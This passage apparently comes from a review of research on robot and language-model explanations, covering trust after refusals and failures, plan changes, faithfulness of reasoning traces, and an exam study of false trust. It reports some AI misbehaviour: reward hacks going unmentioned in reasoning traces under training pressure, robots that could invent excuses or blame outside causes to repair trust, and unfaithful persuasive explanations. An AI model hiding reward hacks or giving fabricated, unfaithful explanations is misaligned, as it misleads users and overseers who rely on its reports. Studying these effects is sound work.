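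According to Gurney and colleagues' summary, people who heard about both the robot's decisions and its learning complied more and made more correct decisions than either other group. The difference seemed to come from people who were willing to leave their gear off when the robot said a building was safe.

This gain may not reflect better judgement of when the robot was wrong. The robot made only five mistakes in 45 buildings, so people would have been right more often simply by obeying it more. Unlike the 2016 and 2018 results, this one doesn't show that people rejected more bad advice. The experiment also didn't include a confidence level, so it leaves open which of the two original forms works better.

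### Overriding the robot doesn't teach it anything

All these experiments measure when people override the robot, not whether the robot learns their values. Unlike the recommender in the Michigan search task, these robots infer nothing about people's priorities from their choices. The one robot that did learn was learning how much to rely on its sensors.

The scoring also doesn't account for personal values. A decision counts as correct if the person wears the gear in a dangerous building or leaves it off in a safe one. Someone who accepts the robot's estimate of a 15% risk, and wears the gear because that risk is too high for them, is marked wrong if the building turns out to be safe.

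A robot with the wrong values could also give accurate explanations of both kinds. The robot in the café case advised going in unprotected because it counted a death as five lost minutes. If it had counted a death as ten, the expected loss would have been about 1.5 minutes and it would have recommended the gear. Its 85% confidence that the café was safe and its sensor readings would have been the same. To discover the difference, the teammate would need to know how the robot weighs their life against their time, which none of the tested explanations included.

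## Explaining refusals, failures and changes of plan

The reconnaissance robots gave an explanation at every building, even when nothing unusual had happened. A robot can instead explain itself only when it surprises people, such as when it refuses a request, fails at a task or leaves the agreed route. An explanation then can repair trust and tell people what to do next.

### Trust after a refusal

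In Webb and colleagues' firefighting game, a player and a robot search a burning building together. The player can put out some fires alone but needs the robot for others. Halfway through, the player calls the robot to a fire that needs them both, and it doesn't come for 30 seconds. The player doesn't know that the robot is helping a bystander leave the building.

The robot replied to 19 of the 38 participants with only "I'm busy." It gave the other 19 a reason explanation, saying that it couldn't come yet because it had to "go help someone evacuate the building first". The rest of the game was the same for everyone. At nine points, participants rated their current trust in the robot.

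| Average trust (1 to 10) | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Straight after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by more than three points in both groups. By the end, players who had heard the reason had regained almost all of their lost trust, and the others had regained about half. The two groups' final ratings differed significantly (p = 0.026). Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to the refusal at first and consider the reason only later. The robot's return to help with the remaining fires may also have mattered, because it confirmed what the word "first" had implied.

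A longer trust questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives much weaker support. Scores out of 100 fell by 6.4 points after "I'm busy" and by 5.8 points after the reason. These falls are nearly the same size, but Webb and colleagues count them in favour of the explanation because only the larger one was significant (p = 0.047 against 0.090). They also used a test designed for separate groups to compare the same people before and after, which can miss real changes. Ratings of the robot's integrity and of how far it acted as part of the team rose in the group that heard the reason and fell in the other. A stated priority should affect these two ratings in particular, although single questions answered by 38 people are noisy.

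The longer message was also more polite than "I'm busy", and it implied that help would come later. A polite refusal with a promise to return might have restored as much trust without giving a reason. Players also had to use the robot for some fires, so the game couldn't show whether those who trusted the robot more would have chosen to call it more often.

Players also could not check whether the bystander existed, so a robot that invented one would presumably have regained just as much trust. Webb and colleagues cite a navigation study by Bai and Chen in which a robot repaired trust best by blaming an outside cause and worst by admitting a lack of integrity. If this holds more widely, designers who choose explanations by how well they repair trust will end up with robots that blame outside causes.

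### Warning of a failure or explaining it afterwards

Sometimes a robot can tell that it is about to fail. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, compared warning people at that point with explaining the failure once it had happened. They showed 186 people three videos of a robot that was supposed to pick up a screw and put it in a tray called a caddy. In one video the screw bin was empty, in another the experimenter moved it while the robot was looking for screws, and in the third the caddy was out of reach. Each person saw all three problems and all three kinds of message, one of each per video:

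- **Bare admission:** the robot said that it could not complete its task.
- **Later explanation:** after failing, it named the goal it had missed and the action that had failed. For example, it could not pick up a screw because it was not able to detect one.
- **Advance warning:** it named the condition that had gone wrong and said which goal it would therefore miss.

The warnings depend on small programs that keep checking the robot's assumptions as it works, such as whether its camera picture is up to date. When an assumption fails, the robot can report the problem before attempting the action that depends on that assumption. Without these checks, the robot can identify which action failed but not why.

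| | Bare admission | Later explanation | Advance warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Identified the cause: empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Identified the cause: moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Identified the cause: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| "Explained at an appropriate time" (1 to 7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |

Trust was significantly higher with the later explanation than with the bare admission, and higher still with the warning. Of the 186 people, 127 said they preferred the warning.

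The later explanation raised trust but did little to help people diagnose the problem. When the bin was empty, 52% of those who heard it wrongly concluded that the robot had failed to detect screws that were in the bin, compared with 5% of those who heard the bare admission. The robot's statement that it couldn't detect a screw was true, but a co-worker who misunderstood it this way might adjust the camera instead of refilling the bin. Participants didn't have to fix anything, so the researchers didn't measure how often a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong help.

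The warnings came earlier than the later explanations, but they also gave the cause. Diagnosis probably improved because people were told the cause, since a robot that named the empty bin a few seconds after failing would have given them the same information. People also judged the timing of the later explanation more appropriate than that of the bare admission, although both came at the same point in the robot's program, so the timing ratings partly reflect content. One participant complained that the robot had stood still for quite a while and then reported a failure without explaining it.

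Timing itself did seem to affect whether people thought the robot should have spoken sooner. They agreed with this less when the robot gave a warning (3.7 out of 7) than when it explained afterwards (4.9), and the two late messages did not differ significantly. This fits the results for the automated car, which people trusted most when it explained its actions beforehand, and for the medicine bottle robot, whose text summary came only at the end. A warning also has the practical advantage that someone can still refill the bin before the robot reaches into it, but testing this would require participants who can step in.

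### Admitting a mistake without knowing its cause

A robot may detect that something has gone wrong without being able to identify what. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people took turns with a one-armed robot to complete six Tangram puzzles, in which seven flat pieces fill an outline. The robot failed by design in three of them. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if holding a piece.

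Each person experienced three robot responses to failure. In the no-awareness condition, the robot continued in silence. In the partial-awareness condition, it said "Something might have gone wrong with me", apologised, and asked the person to make any necessary fixes. In the full-awareness condition, it named the mistake, apologised and, if it had missed or misplaced a piece, corrected the error.

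After a failed grasp, people trusted the robot more when it showed partial or full awareness of the failure than when it stayed silent (p < 0.001 for both). Trust did not differ significantly between partial and full awareness (p = 0.15). The pattern was the same for the misplaced piece (p = 0.49 for partial versus full awareness). Trust after one failure also depended on how the robot had handled the previous one, so staying silent about a mistake can affect trust after the next.

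These results don't establish that a vague admission works as well as a full explanation. If the design was evenly balanced, each combination of failure and response occurred only 18 times, and full awareness scored slightly higher in the estimates. Full awareness also combined an explanation with a repair, while partial awareness gave the person a task. Naming the cause may have had a benefit that the repair masked, or the repair may have produced the whole benefit. Tabatabaei and colleagues had told people beforehand that the robot could detect some of its own mistakes. Silence may therefore have looked like a second failure, which would make both spoken responses seem better than they would to someone with no such expectation.

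None of the responses reliably changed trust after the robot froze. People considered freezing the least serious failure, and one person compared it to processing time. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that mentioning the pause may have damaged trust by drawing attention to something people would otherwise have excused. The idea is reasonable, but the differences they found were not significant.

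The participants' comments are the only evidence about help and correction. When the robot stayed silent, one person felt "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". The request to make fixes made it clear that help was wanted, and some people liked solving the problem together. Others thought the robot should have noticed and repaired its own mistake. The vague request could work well when the fault is easy to see, as with a missing puzzle piece. It would have been much less useful in LeMasurier and colleagues' videos, where most people who heard the robot only admit that it had failed misjudged two of the three problems.

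### Changes of plan, explained with or without a question

A robot that changes its plan can explain why at once or wait until someone asks. Waiting saves people from explanations they don't need, but it works only if they notice the change and ask. *Towards Human–Robot Teaming* (Chiou, Demir and colleagues, 2021) compared these strategies in a rescue mission built in Minecraft.

Each of the 60 participants watched a robot's video feed as it searched a partly collapsed building, and marked victims and structural changes on a paper map. The robot left its planned route when debris blocked a room or a hole in a wall offered another way in. A hidden researcher controlled it and replied by text with scripted phrases. Four groups of 15 people each completed two missions of 20 minutes:

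- **Always explain:** the robot gave its reason for each change of plan and answered any further questions.
- **Explain if asked:** it gave a reason only when the participant asked.
- **Trained to ask:** it also waited for questions, but during practice the participant had to start the conversation by asking it something.
- **Never explain:** it sent updates about its progress but replied to requests for a reason that it couldn't help.

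Chiou and colleagues added the training because most people in a pilot asked nothing when the robot left it to them to ask questions. Trained people asked more questions than untrained people, but mainly about facts such as where the robot was. They did not ask "why" more often.

The extra communication brought no measurable benefit. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of victims they marked correctly (p = 0.73) or in the accuracy of their maps, which measured shared awareness (p = 0.14). People who always received explanations drew more accurate maps than those trained to ask (p = 0.02), but this was one of six uncorrected comparisons between groups, made after an overall test found no significant difference. Trust and workload did not differ significantly either.

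Chiou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a moderate level of explanation best supports performance and awareness. Their evidence is a regression across all four groups, in which both scores rise and then fall as the number of explanations increases. However, only answers to "why" questions counted as explanations. Reasons the robot gave unprompted counted as ordinary updates, so the group that always received explanations had fewer "explanations" than the groups that had to ask. If the regression used the raw counts, the fitted curves peak at about one answered question per mission. Someone who repeatedly asks "why" has probably lost track of the robot, in which case confusion would explain both the questions and the poor map.

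The experiment could also have missed a benefit of explanations. The people who always received them happened to have the least experience with Minecraft, rating themselves 3.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.7 in the group that received explanations if they asked. The video also often showed the blocked door or the hole in the wall, which made the robot's reason obvious. In the firefighting game, the player didn't know the cause of the refusal, so the explanation added more information.

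Trust may have been the same in every group of the previous experiment because even the robot that never explained itself reported its progress. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) included a silent robot in an online experiment in which 72 people worked with a virtual robot on two simulated rescue tasks. One of the other robots told people what it was doing, another also told them why, and a third adapted how it communicated to the situation. In general, people trusted and understood a robot more when it communicated. A comparison with a silent robot measures the effect of communicating at all, so it can show a benefit even where adding reasons to ordinary updates would make no difference.

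### Asking about a plan in one's own words

People may also ask few questions because they don't know what to ask. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, 2026) saw this problem in a pilot of a planning program and added a language model that suggests questions. Their main experiment, with 131 people, compared a language-model chat with a menu of fixed questions and template answers.

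Participants planned a family's afternoon, which was too short for everything on the list. In the paper's simplified example, a parent can't both cook dinner and take the children to a match, but can combine either with shopping. If the match is worth 3 points, dinner 2 and shopping 1, the best plan is the match and shopping, for 4 points. The program can identify which goals conflict, but only the participant knows how many points each is worth. If the participant asks how to fit in dinner, the program can answer that it would mean dropping the match, and the participant then decides whether dinner is worth that.

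The language model translated each question into a formal query, a separate program worked out the conflicts and computed the answer, and the model put that answer into everyday words. The real task had 19 goals with 224 conflicts between them, and a time limit of 15 minutes.

| | Fixed questions | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|
| Points for the best plan, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Found the best possible plan | 14% | 15% |
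| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |
| Time taken (minutes) | 14.0 | 13.9 |

People who used the chat rated the explanations significantly more helpful for improving their plans and for making the task easier, but their plans were hardly any better. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −1.2 to +1.8 points, so a large benefit is unlikely on this task. Fouilhé and colleagues also saw a non-significant trend towards better plans after the same number of attempts, especially early on, which would mean reaching an acceptable plan in fewer steps.

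People in the chat group asked fewer questions but didn't necessarily receive less information, because one question could lead to several queries. Asking whether any other goal would still fit, for example, made the program check every remaining goal. The average person's 11 questions led to about 42 such queries. People picked 62% of their questions from the suggestions, so much of the apparently free conversation was also a choice from a short menu.

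In the chat group, people who asked more questions tended to find better plans (a correlation of 0.33), but this was not true in the fixed-menu group. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat helps those who use it most. An equally plausible explanation is that more capable or motivated people both asked more questions and planned better, since participants chose how many questions to ask.

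The model correctly identified both the type and the subject of 91 of 100 sampled questions. The researchers did not check whether its summaries of the answers were accurate, so the people who gave the higher ratings found the explanations helpful without knowing whether each one was right. All participants received explanations, and the study did not report trust.

### Explaining when the person's plan seems to differ

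A robot that waits for questions can't help someone who doesn't realise anything is wrong. The robot in *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020) watches what its partner does and explains when the partner seems to be following a different plan. In one example, the robot is slicing lettuce for a salad they are making together and expects its partner to fetch a plate, but the partner goes to get more lettuce.

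The robot keeps a probability for each plan the person might be following. After every movement, it updates them with

new probability ∝ e^(−difference / T) × λⁿ × old probability

The difference measures how far the person's path is from the one the plan would call for, and T sets how much such differences count. n is the number of times the robot has already explained that plan, and λ > 1 reflects how much of an explanation people are likely to retain.

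Suppose the person is at first equally likely to be fetching the plate or the lettuce. Their path differs by 3 from a walk to the plate and by 1 from a walk to the lettuce, and T is 1. Without any earlier explanation, the probability that they are fetching the plate falls from 50% to about 12%. If that is below the robot's threshold, the robot explains its own goal, adds that "your expected goal is getting the plate", and shows pictures of the kitchen before and after the action. If it had already explained this once and λ were 2, the same path would lower the probability only to about 21%, because the robot assumes the person has taken in some of the explanation.

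Gao and colleagues tested the method with students who made two orders of apple juice with a robot in a video game. Ten students received an explanation whenever the robot inferred a mismatch, ten received one whenever they had done nothing for 9.3 seconds, and seven received none. The researchers excluded two others from the group without explanations because they got lost and never finished. Including them would probably have made explanations look better.

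Students who received explanations after a mismatch rated the robot as more helpful than did students who received no explanation (p = 0.023) or explanations after inactivity (p < 0.01). Comparing the two explanation groups is useful because both could receive the same kind of explanation and only the trigger differed. A student who kept working but was doing the wrong thing would never have set off the inactivity timer.

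The evidence on performance is much weaker. Gao and colleagues report that the mismatch group finished the first order faster than the group without explanations (p = 0.044). But the overall difference between the three groups was not significant (p = 0.15), and with that overall result, an ordinary two-sided comparison between two groups could not give a p-value below 0.05, so the 0.044 may come from a one-sided test. There was no sign of a difference on the second order (p = 0.66), probably because everyone had learned the recipe by then.

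The method also assumes that the robot's plan is correct. Gao and colleagues recognise that a mismatch can arise because the person wants something different, but the robot treats this as a mistake and tells the person what they are supposed to do. If the person persists, the robot revises its plan to work around them but learns nothing about their values. This was harmless in a game where everyone wanted apple juice. But if the household robot used this method and its owner was content to risk an old laptop, it would keep reminding them that they are expected to choose the hallway.

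### Early benefits that fade

The cooking game's possible gain in speed disappeared after one order. *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) tested whether an explanation's effect on how closely people supervise a robot also fades. Its 60 participants played the video game Snake while a small robot drove across a colourful map beside them. They had to press a button if the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as one with a comet on a map of space. Half of them also heard that the robot was "programmed to avoid" those squares.

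Each person supervised three runs on three maps, and the robot entered a forbidden square in two of them. Rosenthal and Carter used the video game to measure trust, reasoning that people who trust a robot watch it less and play better. On the first two maps, people who received the explanation pressed more keys and lost the game less often than people who didn't. This advantage was gone by the third map. The change across maps was significant for both key presses (p = 0.045) and losses (p = 0.014), but the differences on individual maps were not, and the explanation had no overall effect across the three runs.

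The extra attention to the game did not make people worse at supervising the robot. They almost always noticed its errors, and reported them about equally quickly with and without the explanation. The explanation therefore benefited performance, even though it had no overall effect on any trust rating in the questionnaires. This benefit may not reflect trust, because the explanation also made the task clearer by telling people that they were looking for mistakes. Without it, people may have watched more closely because they expected the robot to cross comets regularly.

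Everyone saw the maps in the same order, and the number of forbidden squares varied from three to ten, so the fading could come from the third map rather than from experience. Rosenthal and Carter told participants that each map had a different robot. If experience was the cause, people must have applied what they had learned about one robot to what they thought was another.

The explanation also changed how people judged errors. Those who knew that the robot was supposed to avoid the squares rated it as malfunctioning more when it entered one than when it made no error. Those who hadn't received the explanation gave ratings between these two after an error. A robot that explains its behavior in advance can look worse after an error than one that doesn't, because people have a standard to judge it by.

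The benefit of explaining grew over time in the firefighting game but shrank here, perhaps because people here could learn more by watching. After seeing a robot cross a few maps, they can tell that it usually avoids certain squares, so the explanation adds little. In the firefighting game, a player who doesn't know about the bystander can't work out why the robot stayed away, however long they play. People may therefore still need a robot to explain its priorities long after they have learned how it usually behaves.

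## Arguments for an AI's answer, and arguments for and against it

For most of the robots so far, designers wrote the sentences of the explanation and the robot's own planner supplied the content. When the reconnaissance robot stated a confidence of 85%, it had used the same figure to work out its advice. A language model can write an explanation that has no connection to how the robot reached its decision. It can argue equally fluently that the hallway or the living room is the best route for the household robot's glass of water, depending on which it is asked to defend.

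An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the system reached its decision. Suppose the household robot has no feature for laptops and takes the hallway because the living-room rug slows its wheels. A language model detects the laptop in the camera image and generates the explanation, "This route keeps water away from your laptop." The statement is true, but the owner will probably conclude that the robot considers the laptop when choosing a route, although it would carry the water right past the laptop if the room had no rug.

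Many language models now write a long *reasoning trace* before they answer, which reads like a record of how they solved the problem. However, research cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that models did not always follow their written reasoning, and that a correct trace was only loosely related to a correct answer. Companies often show users a summary of the trace, which is a step further from how the model reached its answer. A *post-hoc* explanation is written after the answer, sometimes by a different model that has no information about how the answer was reached. Training can also reduce what a trace discloses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written thoughts. This pressure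 raised the share of reward hacks (ways of earning reward without doing the task properly) that went unmentioned from 11.2% to 36.4%.

People may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explain a model's predictions, with and without a language model's commentary. The commentary raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, with the largest increases among people with the least experience of such charts. However, the experiment didn't test whether participants read the charts correctly.

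### Exam answers that people couldn't check

Palod and colleagues studied whether explanations help people spot wrong answers when they can't work out the right ones. DeepSeek's R1 model answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the advanced entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. The participants were high-school graduates, who knew enough to follow an explanation but rarely enough to solve the problem.

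Each person judged whether eight of the model's answers were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Four of the eight answers were right and four were wrong. Everyone saw the same four problems, plus four that the researchers drew at random for each person. There were 25 people in each of five groups, which saw the question, the answer and one of the following:

- nothing else
- R1's full reasoning trace
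- a summary of the trace in under 250 words, by another language model
- up to 250 words of arguments for the answer, by DeepSeek's V3 model
- up to 250 words of arguments for the answer and up to 250 against it, also by V3

V3 wrote the one-sided arguments from the question and R1's answer, with an instruction to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. It had no access to R1's reasoning, so its arguments couldn't be a faithful account of how R1 had found the answer. Yet 83% of the time, people said these arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 72% for two-sided arguments, 64% for summaries and 57% for traces, the only text that R1 had produced on the way to its answer. The two-sided arguments differed significantly from each of the other three forms on this measure (p = 0.007 for summaries and p < 0.001 for the others).

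One problem, for example, was to find the area under the curve x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) between −π/2 and π/2, with four possible answers. R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2, about 0.47. V3 argued for this answer by outlining the standard derivation. It argued against the answer by listing mistakes someone could make, such as a sign error that would give π²/4 + 2, about 4.47, but it didn't show that R1 had made any of them.

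Someone who can't do the integral learns from this list that mistakes are possible, but not whether this answer contains one. A simple check would be more useful. The curve never rises above 0.55 and the interval is about 3.14 wide, so the area must be less than 1.73, which rules out 4.47. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues that gives some support for this. In it, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones.

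### How many wrong answers people accepted

*Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are right, and false trust is the share that are wrong, so the two add up to 100%. *Recall* is the share of right answers that people accept, and *accuracy* is the share of all their judgments that are correct.

Since half of the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of right answers people accepted and the share of wrong answers they rejected. The share of wrong answers they accepted is therefore

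wrong answers accepted = 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy

For the trace, this gives 1 + 0.760 − 1.208 = 0.552, or about 55%.

| Group | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53.8% | 53% |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 55.4% | 64.6% | 56.2% | 52% |
| Arguments for | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58% |
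| Arguments for and against | 59.1% | 67.7% | 60.4% | 47% |

A separate table in the paper gives the last column directly, as 54.2%, 54.0%, 51.0%, 58.0% and 46.9%. These figures differ slightly from the ones in the column, probably because the two tables count slightly different numbers of people.

None of the groups did well. Flipping a coin or accepting every answer would give 50% accuracy. People who saw only the answer did barely better, and even the best groups misjudged about four answers in ten.

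### Whether only two-sided arguments helped

Palod and colleagues conclude that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They describe traces and one-sided arguments as persuasive but not informative, because these made people accept more answers, right or wrong.

Their own figures don't support this. People were equally accurate with the trace and with the two-sided arguments, at 60.4%. If the percentages come from 96 right and 96 wrong answers in each group, which fits the table, the trace group accepted 73 right answers and 53 wrong ones, while the two-sided group accepted 65 and 45, eight fewer of each. The two-sided arguments therefore made people more sceptical than the trace did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

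A more direct measure of this ability is the share of right answers people accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted. This gap was 8 percentage points with the answer alone, 12 with the summary, 17 with one-sided arguments and 21 with either the trace or the two-sided arguments. Even the one-sided arguments raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 5, although this difference could be due to chance.

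Two more specific claims by Palod and colleagues also fail. They write that only the two-sided form brought false trust below the level of the answer-only group, but all four forms did. False trust was 47.3% with the answer only, 43.9% with one-sided arguments, 43.6% with summaries, 41.9% with traces and 40.9% with two-sided arguments. They also write that only the two-sided group accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than the answer-only group. The summary group also did both, and so did the trace group in the direct figures, though only very slightly.

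What the two-sided arguments did achieve was the lowest share of wrong answers accepted. The paper's regressions, which allow for differences between people and between problems, compare each of the other groups with the two-sided one:

| p-value against arguments for and against | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.032 | 0.156 | 0.112 |
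| Reasoning trace | 0.933 | 0.139 | 0.072 |
| Summary of the trace | 0.420 | 0.474 | 0.702 |
| Arguments for | 0.464 | 0.017 | 0.114 |

Two results have p-values below 0.05. People judged more accurately with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone, and they accepted fewer wrong answers with two-sided than with one-sided arguments. Neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for the four comparisons in its column, which would lower the threshold to 0.0125.

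The accuracy result is fragile for another reason. The plain difference between the two groups is 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to +17.0. The regression's margin of error is about a quarter smaller than the plain comparison's, which is odd, because allowing for differences between people normally makes it larger. The regressions never compare the trace with the answer alone, but the plain difference in accuracy between those two is about the same size, so the evidence that traces helped is about as strong as the evidence that two-sided arguments did.

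With about 100 wrong answers per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 20 percentage points in the share of wrong answers people accepted. The largest difference observed was 11 points, so the experiment does not establish whether two-sided arguments have an advantage.

The two-sided text could also be twice as long as the one-sided text, and its second heading told people that the answer might be incorrect. A one-line warning might have made them just as sceptical. Palod and colleagues did not test a warning alone or arguments against the answer alone, so they could not tell whether the content of the arguments mattered.

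### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Before seeing the AI's answer, people said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or couldn't solve it. Those who claimed to know it also had to give their own answer first. The table shows accuracy, with false trust in brackets.

| Group | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
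| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| Arguments for | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

Two-sided arguments did best on both measures when people thought they might solve the problem. These people probably knew enough to judge whether an objection was serious. When people couldn't solve the problem, the trace did slightly better on both measures, although Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments here too. One-sided arguments barely helped them, and their false trust was about as high as with no explanation.

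When people knew the answer, accuracy was lowest with two-sided arguments, at 61.5%. The objections may have led some of them to abandon a correct judgment. But 61.5% matches 8 correct judgments out of 13, so this result could be based on very few cases. The paper reports no significance tests for any of these differences.

People's ratings of helpfulness were a poor guide to what helped them. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and 56% of their judgments were correct, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't. People gave the rating after deciding on the answer, and someone who had just rejected an answer had little reason to praise the reasoning behind it, so these figures don't prove that helpful-looking traces misled them. Still, a designer who relied on the ratings would choose one-sided arguments, the form with which people accepted the most wrong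 answers.

### More confidence, similar predictions

Explanations may instead help people predict what a model will do. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one. For example, if the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, the second might be about a sports car. Participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

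| 28 participants | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Confidence rose by more than a quarter of the scale's range, while accuracy rose by two percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy runs from −3 to +7 points, so the explanations may have had no effect on accuracy. Some of the extra confidence may also have come from considering the same question a second time, which could have been measured with a group that considered it twice without seeing an explanation.

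The explanation's effect on people's predictions depended on the related question. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when that question came with additional facts, but fell from 56% to 54% when GPT-3.5 had written it. When the related question changed an assumption behind the first one, people predicted worse than a coin toss with the explanation (40%) and without it (36%).

Participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question, but that a vivid detail could mislead. One participant read that a national programme provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict the model's answer about how many pupils are guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers' work with more dangerous jobs, and one participant took this to mean that the model would judge police work dangerous. In cases like this,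 people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and explanations seemed to help the models far more than they helped people. Average accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one. The models predicted a larger set of answers, from three systems instead of one, so the comparison with people isn't exact. The difference is still a reason not to choose explanations for people by testing them on simulated users.

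Confidence and accuracy can also rise together. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, and a language model's explanations raised their accuracy by about 29% and their confidence by about 25%. The accuracy gain is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model was right. If it usually was, its explanations could improve people's accuracy simply by persuading them to agree. The exam experiment ruled this out by making half of the answers wrong.

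### From exam answers to a robot's plans

A person who supervises a robot often can't check its plan either, and may have only the explanation to judge it by. Researchers who test a language model's explanations of such plans should therefore separate the results for right and wrong plans, as Palod and colleagues did for right and wrong answers.

The frequency of errors doesn't carry over, because few people would keep a robot that was wrong half the time. Suppose the household robot makes 100 proposals and 90 are right, and its owner accepts right and wrong ones at the same rates as people did in the exam experiment:

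| Out of 100 plans | Good plans rejected | Bad plans accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 21.6 | 5.5 | 73 |
| Arguments for and against | 29.1 | 4.7 | 66 |

In the exam experiment, two-sided arguments led people to reject one right answer for every wrong one. Here they would lead the owner to reject nine good plans for every bad one. That is worthwhile if a bad plan ruins a laptop and rejecting a good one wastes 20 seconds. If both mistakes are equally bad, the owner would do better to accept every plan, which gives 90 correct decisions. People would probably become less suspicious of a robot that was usually right, so the actual numbers would differ.

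Arguments against a robot's plan also differ from arguments against an exam answer. The exam arguments were guesses about where the AI might have gone wrong, and most participants lacked the expertise to judge them. An argument against the hallway is that the water will arrive 20 seconds later. This is true even if the hallway is the right choice, and the owner needs no expertise to decide whether 20 seconds matter. The full explanations in the scout game gave benefits and costs of this kind. Two-sided explanations may therefore help people more with a robot's plans than with exam answers, provided that the stated costs are real. They may not be, because a language model told to argue against a plan will nearly always produce an objection, even when there is no serious one.

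Even an accurate list of pros and cons doesn't show which of them the planner used. For an explanation to be evidence of the robot's values, designers would have to limit the language model to considerations that changed the plan's score. They could test this by removing a consideration from the planner and checking whether the choice changes.

The exam participants judged eight separate problems, which gave them little chance to learn when the AI tended to fail. Someone who lives with a robot sees the results of many of its plans and can learn to discount a persuasive explanation, much as people learned to override the robot with the faulty camera. But this works only for bad plans that fail visibly.

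A mistaken acceptance does further harm when the robot is learning, because the robot treats it as evidence of what the person wants. Suppose the household robot considers its owner equally likely to be safety-first or speed-first, and a one-sided argument persuades a safety-first owner to accept the living-room route. If the robot treats this as the owner's free choice, the probability it assigns to "safety-first" falls from 0.5 to about 0.11. If it instead allows for the owner's trust in its advice, as the Michigan recommenders did, and that trust is 0.6, the probability falls only to about 0.41. Even that drop is too large if the argument made acceptance more likely than trust alone would have.
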